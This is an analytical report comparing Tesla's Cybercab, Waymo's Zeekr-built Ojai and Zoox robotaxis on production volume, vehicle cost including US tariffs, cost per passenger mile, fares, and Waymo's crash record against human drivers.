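At full capacity, Tesla would build about 340 Cybercabs a day. If it built about 1,000 between April, when volume production began, and early September, it averaged roughly 200 a month, or 2% of capacity. Tesla (2026) reports that it produced 7,004 "Other Models" from July to September, a category that covers everything except the Model 3 and Model Y and so includes the Cybertruck pickup. Even if all 7,004 had been Cybercabs, the line would have run at less than a quarter of its capacity over those three months.

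According to Quartz, Musk said in April that Cybercab output would be "very slow" at first and grow quickly toward the end of the year. He also said the car was unlikely to bring in significant revenue before 2027.

Battery pack capacity is the main limit on Tesla's output across all its models, according to the July update. Tesla is increasing production of its own 4680 cells, partly for the Cybercab. A year's output of 125,000 Cybercabs would need about 6 gigawatt-hours of cells, or 15% of the 40 gigawatt-hours of 4680 capacity Tesla lists in Texas. The Cybercab's small battery eases this constraint, but the car has to share the cells with other models.

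The best evidence of Ojai output comes from shipping documents that the data company ImportGenius analyzed for Forbes. They show more than 2,600 base vehicles arriving in roughly the first seven months of 2026, or about 370 a month. newmobility.news explains that this count is a minimum because it includes only documents that name Zeekr or the model. Waymo has not confirmed the total, and CleanTechnica notes that the customs records don't list Waymo as the recipient. But Zeekr has no other known US customer for the vehicle.

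Imported Ojais still have to be converted into robotaxis. In August 2026, Gizmodo relayed a report of more than 600 finished Ojais outside the Arizona plant. Lewinsky, in *Waymo Opens Zeekr Ojai Robotaxi to All US Riders*, counts nearly 1,000 at the plant, with hundreds already converted, although the article carries a note that it was written using AI. Only about 300 Ojais were in service at the time, so Zeekr was supplying vehicles faster than Waymo was deploying them. One likely reason is that Waymo couldn't charge for Ojai rides in California until mid-August.

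Zoox announced the Hayward factory's capacity when it opened the plant in June 2025. The federal limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12 months would currently stop Zoox from deploying more than a quarter of what it says the factory can eventually build.

### What an Ojai costs

Reports that the Ojai costs $75,000 less than the Jaguar are based on Morgan Stanley estimates, which The Next Web gives as about $125,000 for the Ojai and $200,000 for the Jaguar. *What Waymo's new van means for Tesla* (Molla, January 2026) uses earlier Morgan Stanley estimates to break the Ojai figure into about $38,000 for a similar Zeekr and $85,000 for Waymo's equipment. These add up to $123,000, which leaves only about $2,000 for the tariff.

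Another estimate puts the *total* cost of an Ojai at $75,000. Gary Black Tracker (2026), an account that shares the name of a well-known investor, posted this breakdown in March: $40,000 for the vehicle, $10,000 for sensors, $14,000 for the computer and $10,000 for fitting and shipping. This estimate, too, leaves out the tariff. The essay *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here* gives the same vehicle and sensor figures, but describes the sensor figure as "basically made up".

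The tariff is too large to ignore. According to Carscoops' *Google’s Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), import declarations reportedly value each vehicle at about $38,000, and Forbes puts the tariff rate at 127.5%. The calculation is:

$38,000 × (1 + 1.275) = $86,450

CleanTechnica uses a rate of 102.5%, which gives about $78,000. The difference appears to be a 25% tariff on imported cars. For another Chinese-built electric car, Wove's *Used Tesla Model Y Long Range from China* lists a 100% tariff on Chinese electric vehicles and a further 25%. Adding the ordinary 2.5% duty on cars makes 127.5%, so the higher rate is probably right.

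The cost of Waymo's equipment is the least certain part of the total. Carscoops gives about $25,000 for hardware and software, far below Morgan Stanley's $85,000. Several articles give a figure below $20,000. Lewinsky presents that figure as the current hardware cost, but Newmobility.news' *Waymo starts free ride-hailing with new Ojai robotaxi* (2026) describes it as a target. A target for parts would also exclude installation.

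Battery costs are easier to estimate. For *How is the electric vehicle world shifting?*, UBS took apart five new battery cells and found that one cost $55 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) to make. Fastmarkets estimates that a Tesla 4680 cell costs about $105 per kWh to make in the United States, though its sample came from an early production line. The table uses these figures as the low and high ends of the cost range for the Ojai's 93 kWh battery.

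| Part of an Ojai | Estimated cost | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body, motors and interior | $28,000–33,000 | Declared value of $38,000, less battery cells |
| Battery cells | $5,000–10,000 | $55–105 per kWh |
| Sensors | $10,000 | Gary Black Tracker |
| Computer | $14,000 | Gary Black Tracker |
| Fitting and shipping | $10,000 | Gary Black Tracker |
| Tariff | $48,500 | 127.5% of $38,000 |
| **Total** | **About $120,500** | |

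The total is close to Morgan Stanley's $125,000 only by coincidence. It includes much less for equipment than the bank's estimate, but adds a large tariff that the bank's estimate does not show. If Morgan Stanley were right about the equipment and Waymo also paid the full tariff, an Ojai would cost more than $170,000.

The claim that an Ojai costs less than half as much as a Jaguar appears to come from an August 2026 Electrek article, which other outlets then repeated. The Jaguar costs an estimated $200,000, and the Ojai costs more than half of that once the full tariff is included. The claim could be right if customs officials apply the tariff to a lower value. The Next Web reports a taxable value of $10,000 to $20,000, because Waymo imports stripped-down vehicles. That would cut the tariff to between $12,750 and $25,500, and the total to between about $85,000 and $98,000. But the import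 declarations reportedly show a value of $38,000, and they are better evidence.

The Jaguar's cost is also uncertain. Gary Black Tracker gives $75,000 for the car and $100,000 to $125,000 for the equipment. The Next Web also gives $75,000 for the car, but says the new equipment is expected to cost less than $20,000, a reduction of more than 50%. If the old equipment cost only a little over $40,000, a finished Jaguar would have cost about $115,000 plus installation, and the Ojai would save Waymo very little.

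After the tariff, the Zeekr base vehicle costs about $11,000 more than the Jaguar did. With either figure for the equipment, any saving therefore has to come from cheaper equipment and fitting.

### What a Cybercab costs

When Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in 2024, Musk said it would cost less than $30,000. On 13 November 2026, Tesla invited a limited group of customers to order one for $29,990, plus a subscription of $299 a month, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026).

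The Cybercab is Tesla's cheapest car (Cabral, 2026, *Tesla invites select customers to order their own driverless Cybercab*), but Tesla requires buyers to keep an active subscription, which adds almost $3,600 a year. Five years of payments would bring the total to nearly $48,000. Musk thinks the fee is too high, according to *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

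A car's price is weak evidence of what it costs to build. Tesla could sell the Cybercab at a loss and make the money back from subscriptions, or accept losses on early cars because it expects to build later ones more cheaply.

Tesla's accounts give a rough benchmark for the Cybercab's cost. In the second quarter of 2026, Tesla reported $16.9 billion in costs for automotive sales and delivered about 472,500 cars, not counting leased cars, which is about $35,700 per car. To break even at $29,990, it would have to build a Cybercab for 16% less than its average car. To match that quarter's margin on car sales, about 16% excluding regulatory credits, it would have to cut the cost to roughly $25,300.

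That seems achievable at high volume for a car with two seats, two doors and about half as many parts as a Model 3, but much less likely at a few hundred cars a month. If a factory's tools cost $100 million, for example, they add $1,000 to the cost of each car if the company builds 100,000, but $100,000 if it builds 1,000. The early Cybercabs may therefore well have cost far more than $30,000 each.

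The Cybercab's small battery lowers its cost, but by less than some early reports of a 35 kWh capacity suggested. The Driven's *Tesla Cybercab specs reveal 680 km range* (2026) reports that federal certification documents show about 48 kWh. At $105 per kWh, the cells cost about $5,000.

The Cybercab can use a battery this size because it consumes only 165 watt-hours per mile. A larger car that consumed 250 would need about 72 kWh to travel the same 288 miles. The extra 24 kWh of cells would cost $1,300 to $2,500 and, at the energy density Fastmarkets measured for the 4680 cell, weigh about 100 kg. That weight would require a slightly stronger body and brakes, and would also increase energy use.

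If Zeekr pays as little as $55 per kWh, the cells in an Ojai cost about as much as those in a Cybercab, despite having almost twice the capacity. The tariff then more than doubles the cost of the Ojai's cells.

Having two seats instead of four probably saves Tesla more than the battery does, because the car needs less metal, glass and wiring, two fewer seat belts, and two fewer doors with their hinges, windows and locks. Tesla hasn't published how much any of these changes saves.

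### What a Zoox costs

Zoox's costs are harder to estimate because the company buys parts for few vehicles and sells none. If the production vehicle still has the 133 kWh battery that Zoox announced in 2020, the battery's cells cost between $7,300 and $13,900, compared with about $5,000 for the Cybercab's.

The Zoox also needs steering equipment at both ends, 16 airbags and four sensor pods. But with only about a hundred vehicles, design and tooling probably cost more than the parts. A Zoox therefore likely costs much more to build today than a Cybercab. Whether it costs more than an Ojai depends on how Zoox spreads the design and tooling costs over future vehicles.

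### How much of the gap sensors explain

Lidar used to be one of the most expensive parts of a driverless car, but carmakers can now buy it cheaply. In late 2024 Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer, announced that its ATX lidar for consumer cars would sell for under $200. *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here* puts the price of car radars and cameras at hundreds of dollars each or less.

If each of the Ojai's 23 cameras, lidars and radars cost $200, the set would cost $4,600. Waymo probably pays more, because it designs much of its equipment itself and orders far smaller numbers than a large carmaker. The $10,000 estimate is therefore plausible, though poorly sourced.

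The next table compares the Ojai's estimated cost with the Cybercab's list price. For a Tesla's sensors, it uses the 2024 estimate of $400 that Contrary Research cited.

| | Ojai | Cybercab | Difference | Share of gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tariff on the vehicle | $48,500 | None | $48,500 | 54% |
| Sensors | $10,000 | $400 | $9,600 | 11% |
| Everything else | $62,000 | $29,600 | $32,400 | 36% |
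| **Total** | **$120,500** | **$30,000** | **$90,500** | |

Even if the Ojai's sensors cost twice as much as this, they would explain only about a fifth of the gap. Without sensors, an Ojai would still cost around $110,000. Combining several kinds of sensor data may also require more processing power, but a car that relies on cameras needs a capable computer too.

Without the tariff, which is unrelated to how the vehicle drives, an Ojai would cost about $72,000. The gap with the Cybercab would shrink to $42,000, and sensors would account for about 23% of it. Where Waymo buys its vehicles therefore affects their cost much more than its choice of sensors does.

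### The connected-vehicle rule

The tariff makes Chinese-built cars expensive, and a separate Commerce Department rule could keep some of them out of the country. The Biden administration finalized the rule in January 2025 out of concern that China or Russia could collect data through connected cars or interfere with them remotely.

The rule covers two kinds of technology: the systems a car uses to communicate with the outside world, such as cellular modems, and the software of automated driving systems. According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, the restrictions arrive in stages:

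- From model year 2027, companies may not import or sell connected vehicles containing covered software from suppliers with close enough ties to China or Russia.
- Also from model year 2027, manufacturers with such ties may not sell new connected vehicles containing the covered technology in the United States, even if they build them there.
- From model year 2030, companies may not import communications hardware from such suppliers. For parts without a model year, the date is 1 January 2029.

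According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), companies must also file a declaration that they comply at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year, and certify that they have checked their supply chains.

In response to the rule, Waymo imports vehicles that can't connect to anything. It calls them "base vehicles" in regulatory filings, according to InsideEVs, and adds its own US-developed equipment in Mesa. Waymo supported the rule when the government proposed it. In a January 2025 statement reproduced in techyes' *Waymo says its China-made, next-gen vehicle platform is still a go*, a spokesperson said Waymo did not expect the rule to affect its use of the Zeekr platform.

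This seems to meet the restrictions on software and hardware, as long as none of the equipment Waymo adds comes from a restricted supplier. The restriction on manufacturers is a little harder to meet, because Zeekr belongs to a Chinese group and the finished Ojai is a connected vehicle. Compliance seems to depend on the government treating Waymo, not Zeekr, as the connected vehicle's manufacturer. It helps that Waymo operates its Ojais instead of selling them. The department can also authorize exceptions.

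The Next Web reports that a US senator has publicly questioned the arrangement, and de Boer's *Meet Ojai, Waymo's New Chinese-Made Robotaxi* describes wider security concerns in Congress. Removing Zeekr's communications equipment addresses the most direct concern, that a Chinese company could receive data from the cars, but Waymo still depends on Zeekr for the body, battery and motors. Tesla and Zoox build their vehicles in the United States and would benefit commercially if Congress tightened the rule.

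### If Zeekr stopped supplying vehicles

Waymo could keep growing for some time without new deliveries. By August 2026 it appeared to have about 2,900 Ojais in the country not yet in service, though it may use some for testing. Imports surged in 2026, and Waymo may have been stockpiling vehicles before the model-year 2027 restrictions, but it hasn't said so.

After that, Waymo would probably turn to the Hyundai Ioniq 5, which Hyundai builds in the United States. EV Magazine's *Waymo Debuts the Ojai, Its First Purpose-Built Electric Robotaxi* reports a supply agreement for 50,000 of them. The Mesa plant can fit the same driving system to different models, so Waymo would not have to start over with the Ioniq 5.

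Waymo's cost per vehicle might fall if it switched to the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Hyundai listed the 2026 model from about $35,000, less than half the $86,500 that an Ojai costs after the tariff and before Waymo adds any equipment. Waymo would lose the Ojai's sliding doors, flat floor and low step, along with much of the benefit of the years it spent developing the vehicle. It would still need Zeekr's parts to repair the Ojais already on the road, and a political decision that stopped vehicle imports might make those parts harder to get too.

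## From vehicle price to the cost of a passenger mile

A robotaxi company spreads the price of each car over hundreds of thousands of miles. It also pays for charging, repairs, staff and the miles the car drives empty. With the illustrative figures below, a $50,000 difference in vehicle price comes to about $1.36 on an average ride in California. That is enough to matter in a taxi business, but empty driving and staff can easily cost as much.

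### The formula

The cost of a passenger mile, meaning a mile with at least one passenger aboard, is:

cost per passenger mile = ((price − resale value) / lifetime miles + running cost per mile + staff cost per mile) / (1 − share of empty miles)

The first term is depreciation, the value the vehicle loses over its life divided by the miles it drives. Resale value is probably low for an Ojai or a Zoox, since no other company uses either vehicle. Lifetime miles depend on how heavily the fleet is used. In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 vehicles driving more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). That is about 69,000 miles per vehicle a year, so a car would reach 300,000 miles in a little over four years.

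Running cost covers energy, repairs, tires, cleaning and insurance. Staff cost covers remote assistance and depot workers. Waymo contracts out some of this work to Moove, which handles vehicle operations, charging and maintenance, according to Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*.

Dividing the cost per mile by (1 − share of empty miles) spreads the cost of empty miles over the paid ones. If half of all miles are empty, each paid mile has to cover the cost of two miles of driving.

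The formula leaves out the costs of engineering, marketing and preparing new cities, which can be enormous but don't rise with each extra mile.

### Waymo's record in California

California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, requires Waymo to report its trips and mileage every quarter. Waymo claims confidentiality for parts of these reports, and the CPUC posts Waymo's redacted versions while it reviews the claims, according to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. The monthly totals are mostly public. Except for the remote-assistance rate, the second-quarter figures below are sums of the monthly totals that Platform Aeronaut extracted from the CPUC's files. That rate and the third-quarter figures come from Hubbard, who used a separate compilation of CPUC data. Both sources give the same share of empty miles for the second quarter.

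| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rides | 4.22 million | 4.08 million |
| Total miles | 28.1 million | 33.3 million |
| Miles with a passenger, per ride | 3.93 | 4.25 |
| Miles to the pickup, per ride | 1.0 | About 1.2 |
| Miles with no booking, per ride | 1.8 | About 2.7 |
| Share of miles without a rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |

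Waymo drove 5.2 million more miles than in the previous quarter, about 85% of them without passengers. Nearly all of the rise in the share of empty miles came from cars driving with no booking. Pickup miles stayed at about 15% of the total.

Hubbard suggests three possible reasons. Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, especially in a weak July and August. It may also have been moving cars to prepare for new territory, or spreading them less efficiently while freeway access was only partly back. The data don't show which mattered most, and all three could be true. The freeway closure alone seems to have had little effect, though. In June, when Waymo stayed off freeways all month, its empty share was about 42%, compared with 41% in April.

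These figures are mostly for Jaguars, because Waymo could not charge for Ojai rides in California until mid-August. But empty miles depend more on demand and dispatching than on the car model.

Waymo's share of empty miles is similar to that of ordinary ride-hailing, which research cited by Abdelhalim puts at more than 40%. Waymo drove 64% of its miles without a passenger in August 2023, but the share had leveled off at 43–45% by mid-2025.

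Zoox's record in California looks like an earlier stage of the same process. According to Platform Aeronaut's monthly totals, the share of its miles driven empty fell from about 75% in January 2026 to 57% in June, while monthly rides more than doubled to 13,386. Over the second quarter, 59% of miles were empty and rides averaged 2.2 miles. All these rides were free, and a few were in test cars with a human driver.

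There are no equivalent figures for Tesla. It carries passengers in California under the kind of permit that limousine companies use, which doesn't require quarterly reports, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

### What remote assistance costs

Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. In a filing with the regulator, Waymo distinguishes between stops where staff helped and stops where the car needed the help to proceed, so the count may overstate how often cars were stuck.

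The rate at which cars needed help per mile didn't change between the two quarters, although the cars spent much more time empty. An empty car apparently needs help about as often as one carrying passengers. The formula therefore adds staff cost to every mile driven, before it accounts for empty miles.

In February, Waymo had about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, which is 11,760 agent-hours a week, or 2.9 hours per 1,000 miles. At an assumed $25 per agent-hour, remote assistance costs roughly 7 cents per mile. Waymo's average hourly cost may be lower because some of its agents work overseas.

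Dividing those hours by the number of California stops gives about 36 minutes of paid time per stop. Since agents usually respond within seconds, they probably spend much of their time waiting or handling requests from cars that haven't stopped. A larger fleet should be able to spread that waiting time over more cars, which would lower the cost per mile.

This cost is harder to estimate for Tesla and Zoox. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and none would say how often those staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

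### An illustrative example

Suppose one vehicle costs $30,000 and another costs $80,000. Each drives 300,000 miles and then has no resale value.

- $30,000 / 300,000 miles = 10 cents per mile
- $80,000 / 300,000 miles = 26.7 cents per mile

At Waymo's third-quarter empty share of 47.9%, only 52.1% of those miles have a passenger, so the costs become:

- 10 / 0.521 = about 19 cents per passenger mile
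- 26.7 / 0.521 = about 51 cents per passenger mile

The gap is 32 cents per passenger mile, or $1.36 on a 4.25-mile ride.

The first price is close to the Cybercab's, and the second is slightly above the estimated cost of an Ojai without its tariff. At the full Ojai estimate of about $120,500, the difference from a $30,000 vehicle would be $2.46 per ride.

The next table adds the other costs to show how much the vehicle matters overall. For both vehicles, it assumes 15 cents per mile for running costs and 15 cents per mile for staff. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

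| Assumption | Ride in a $30,000 vehicle | Ride in an $80,000 vehicle | Gap | Extra cost of the dearer vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | $3.26 | $4.62 | $1.36 | 42% |
| Lifetime of 150,000 miles | $4.08 | $6.80 | $2.72 | 67% |
| Lifetime of 600,000 miles | $2.86 | $3.53 | $0.68 | 24% |
| 30% of miles empty | $2.43 | $3.44 | $1.01 | 42% |
| 60% of miles empty | $4.25 | $6.02 | $1.77 | 42% |
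| Staff cost of 5 cents per mile | $2.45 | $3.81 | $1.36 | 56% |
| Staff cost of $1 per mile | $10.20 | $11.56 | $1.36 | 13% |

A low price matters most when vehicles wear out early and need few staff. Doubling the lifetime of both vehicles halves the difference in their purchase cost per mile. The two may not last equally long, though. If the $30,000 vehicle wore out after 112,500 miles, its purchase cost per mile would be the same as that of an $80,000 vehicle that lasted 300,000 miles.

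In the row with a staff cost of $1 per mile, the car averages 20 mph and carries a human safety monitor paid $20 an hour. Removing the monitor then saves about five times as much as buying the cheaper vehicle.

Empty miles raise every cost per passenger mile in proportion, so a company with cheap cars but few customers may have no cost advantage over an established one with expensive cars. The $30,000 vehicle would cost about 98 cents per passenger mile with Zoox's second-quarter share of empty miles, 59%, while the $80,000 vehicle would cost about 96 cents with Waymo's share in the same quarter, 41.1%.

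Waymo's change between the two quarters, from 41.1% to 47.9% empty, is smaller but still adds about 53 cents to the cost of a 4.25-mile ride in the $80,000 vehicle. That is about two-fifths of the gap due to vehicle price.

### Tesla's 20-cent target

Elon Musk has said repeatedly that the Cybercab will cost about 20 cents per mile to run. Teslarati reports that this is meant to be the full cost, covering energy, maintenance, cleaning, depreciation and insurance.

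The Cybercab uses 165 watt-hours per mile, which costs about 2.6 cents at the national average electricity price of $0.16 per kWh. The Miami Herald compares this with 3.8 cents for a Model 3 and 4.8 cents for a Hyundai Ioniq 5. Even against the Hyundai, the Cybercab saves only 2.2 cents per mile, or about 18 cents on a 4.25-mile ride if miles driven empty are included at Waymo's third-quarter share.

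If a Cybercab costs $29,990 and lasts 300,000 miles, depreciation costs 10 cents a mile and energy costs 2.6 cents, leaving 7.4 cents for everything else. At 69,000 miles a year, that comes to about $5,100 per car. A $10 daily cleaning would use $3,650, leaving about $1,450 a year for insurance, tires and repairs. That seems too little for a car that works most of the day.

If the vehicle lasted 600,000 miles, depreciation would fall to 5 cents a mile and the amount left over would rise to 12.4 cents, or about $8,600 a year. The battery would go through more than 2,000 full charges over that distance and might need replacing, but new cells at about $5,000 would add less than a cent per mile.

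The reported list of costs doesn't mention remote assistance or depot staff. If Tesla needed as many remote agents per mile as Waymo, paying them $25 an hour would use up almost all of the 7.4 cents. The target therefore looks achievable only if Cybercabs last well beyond 300,000 miles and Tesla automates far more of the work than Waymo has. The figure also depends on Tesla being able to build the car for what it charges, which is doubtful at the current low volume.

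Even a Cybercab that met the target would cost more than 20 cents per passenger mile. With 47.9% of miles empty, 20 cents per mile driven becomes 38 cents per passenger mile. To reach 20 cents per passenger mile, Tesla would have to cut the cost per mile driven to 10.4 cents, and depreciation over 300,000 miles would account for nearly all of that.

Outside estimates of the full cost per mile vary widely:

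| Estimate | Tesla | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARK Invest, for 2030 (Cybercab and sixth-generation Waymo) | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Live in the Future, without a safety monitor in the Tesla | $0.28 | About $0.65 |
| Sacra | $0.81 | $1.40 |

Briefly's *Elon Musk shares incredible detail about Tesla Cybercab efficiency* relays a forecast from ARK, a fund manager that has long invested in Tesla. The blog Live in the Future puts Tesla's cost 57% below Waymo's, which implies the $0.65 figure. All three estimates put Tesla's cost at roughly half of Waymo's, but they differ so much on the actual amounts that they only weakly support any particular figure.

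### Fares

The best fare comparison is from San Francisco in January 2026, before any of the three purpose-built vehicles carried paying passengers. Obi, a company that compares ride prices, found average fares of $8.17 for Tesla, $15.47 for Lyft, $17.47 for Uber and $19.69 for Waymo, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). Waymo's prices had fallen since Obi's first survey in June 2025. Tesla's customers waited longer, probably because Tesla had far fewer cars.

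The Teslas in the survey still had a human safety driver, and their rides averaged $1.99 per kilometer, or $3.20 per mile (Obi, 2026). At Waymo's third-quarter share of empty miles, a driver who costs $1 per mile driven would cost $1.92 per passenger mile. That leaves $1.28 for the car and everything else, before paying the driver for time spent parked. This makes it plausible that Tesla was subsidizing the rides, as Axios says it probably was. The $8.17 average is therefore a poor guide to what a Cybercab ride will cost once Tesla needs to make money.

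Evidence of Zoox's fares is weak. Live in the Future expected the company to charge "comfort" prices in Las Vegas, which are typically 20% to 40% above standard ride-hailing fares. Tourists may well pay that much to ride in a new kind of vehicle, but that would be little indication of what commuters would pay.

### What the parent companies disclose

None of the three parent companies publishes a profit or loss for its robotaxi business alone. Alphabet comes closest, by including Waymo in a division called Other Bets. That division had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. The loss was $1.43 billion a year earlier.

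Other Bets also sells internet services, so these figures aren't Waymo's alone. The division's revenue rose only 8% in a year, while Waymo's rides in California rose 53%. Either other businesses in the division shrank or Waymo earned less per ride, and Alphabet's figures don't separate the two effects.

Vehicle costs can account for only a small part of a loss this large. Suppose Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars had cost $200,000 each, the high estimate for a Jaguar, and lost all their value over four years. Depreciation would be $50 million a quarter, about 2% of the division's loss. Cheaper vehicles would therefore do little to improve Waymo's results now. They will matter more if the fleet grows to many times its present size, because depreciation grows with the fleet while much of the engineering cost does not.

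Tesla includes its robotaxi service in its company-wide results. Tesla's operating income fell 56% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, as spending on AI and its Optimus robot rose (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*). Revenue was flat at $28.05 billion. Amazon reports results for North America, International and its cloud business, but not for Zoox separately.

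### When extra seats pay

Robotaxi companies generally charge for the whole car, so a third or fourth seat adds no revenue on most rides, which carry only one or two people. Zoox's four-seat vehicles averaged only 1.2 passengers per ride in California in the second quarter of 2026.

The table uses the starting case from the example, with two seats in the $30,000 vehicle and four in the $80,000 one. A group of three or four needs two of the two-seat vehicles but only one four-seat vehicle.

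| People in the group | Cost per person, $30,000 two-seater | Cost per person, $80,000 four-seater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $3.26 | $4.62 |
| 2 | $1.63 | $2.31 |
| 3 | $2.18 | $1.54 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.16 |

The four-seater is cheaper for groups of three or four, but such groups would have to make up about 42% of bookings for a fleet of four-seaters to cost less overall. In Waymo's 2025 data, they made up 9.5%.

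That comparison somewhat overstates the cost of the extra seats, because most of the $50,000 price difference has nothing to do with them. If two more seats instead added $5,000 to the price of a $30,000 car and raised its energy use to that of a Model 3, each ride would cost about 23 cents more. Sending a second two-seater costs $3.26, so the extra seats would save money if more than about 7% of bookings were for three or four people. Based on Waymo's figures, the share is slightly above that.

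The case for extra seats is stronger if groups that can't fit book with a competitor instead. At an assumed fare of $15, each lost booking would cost the company about $11.70 after operating costs, and the seats would pay for themselves if as few as 2% of bookings were for larger groups. A company that already has larger cars nearby would lose few of these bookings, so it has less reason to put four seats in every car.

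## What crash records and recalls show

Waymo is the only one of the three companies with enough miles and published data to compare its safety with that of human drivers. On city streets, its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But most of those miles were in the Jaguar, not the Ojai, and the figure excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes in 2026.

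### What each record counts

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo describes the reporting threshold as any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, thinks the threshold is unclear. The institute also points out that most companies don't report how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

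Companies can withhold parts of these reports as confidential. In 2025 Tesla withheld the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes, which made it hard for outsiders to tell what the cars had done. It isn't clear how much Tesla redacts now. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) raises a similar problem with Tesla's data on driver-assistance software, which needs a human at the wheel.

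California's utilities regulator collects its own reports, which count any contact, however minor. In the third quarter of 2026 Waymo reported 201 collisions in the state, or 6.0 per million miles, according to Hubbard. The rate was down from 10.4 in the second quarter, when Waymo reported 291 collisions, and was the lowest in the seven quarters of data available. The fall is too large to plausibly be chance. Waymo drove more empty miles in the third quarter, but collisions per ride also fell, by about 29%.

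The 6.0 figure can't be fairly compared with police statistics, because Waymo has to report scratched bumpers and drivers rarely call the police about them. Waymo estimates that in 41% of the crashes it reports to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's figure with that rate would make it look almost twice as bad as human drivers.

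Dividing the number of *crashes* by miles gives only 1.9 per million, which is also the wrong figure. The police count one crash when two human drivers collide, even though both drivers have crashed. A robotaxi company counts every crash its own cars are in, so the fair comparison is with the number of crashed vehicles per mile.

The insurance studies of Waymo count third-party liability claims, which other people make for damage or injuries they blame on the insured vehicle. These claims reflect responsibility better than a crash count does, but they leave out crashes for which nobody files a claim.

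*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates because mileage data is lacking. It covers every company that files federal reports, but its method can't show whether any of them crashes less often than human drivers. For example, front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, yet Waymo has only about half as many of them per mile as human drivers do. Their share is larger because the gap between Waymo and human drivers is even wider for other kinds of crash.

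### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo's latest safety study covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. About 92 million of those were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because busy city centers have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

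| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The study counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or the Waymo was legally parked, because police data also exclude such vehicles.

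These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers. Allowing for random variation in the count of 183, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. The interval for crashes involving a serious injury or death is wider, at about 85% to 99%, because there were only about three, compared with an expected 58. Neither interval accounts for errors in the human benchmark.

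The next table breaks down the injury crashes by type. The second column shows how many crashes of each type human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
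| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo has almost eliminated injury crashes at intersections and those involving only its own car. The improvement in front-to-rear crashes is smaller, possibly because many of them involve another driver hitting a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can do less to prevent. But Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so the table doesn't show how often its cars were hit from behind or whether they had braked needlessly.

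The reduction in injury crashes varies a lot between cities, from 90% in San Francisco to 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human benchmarks differ. Waymo's own rates are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends heavily on how well it has estimated the human crash rate.

### Objections to Waymo's study

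Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark for human drivers to include them. The true share may differ between cities. Without any adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%.

Another objection is that a Waymo has no driver to injure and sometimes carries nobody. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its cars' airbags also fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes, which is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the result.

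Empty miles do affect the comparison in another way, because someone who takes a Waymo instead of driving adds the miles the car travels to the pickup. If 41% of Waymo's miles were empty everywhere, as in California in the second quarter, it would have had about 1.14 injury crashes per million passenger miles, still 70% below the benchmark for human drivers.

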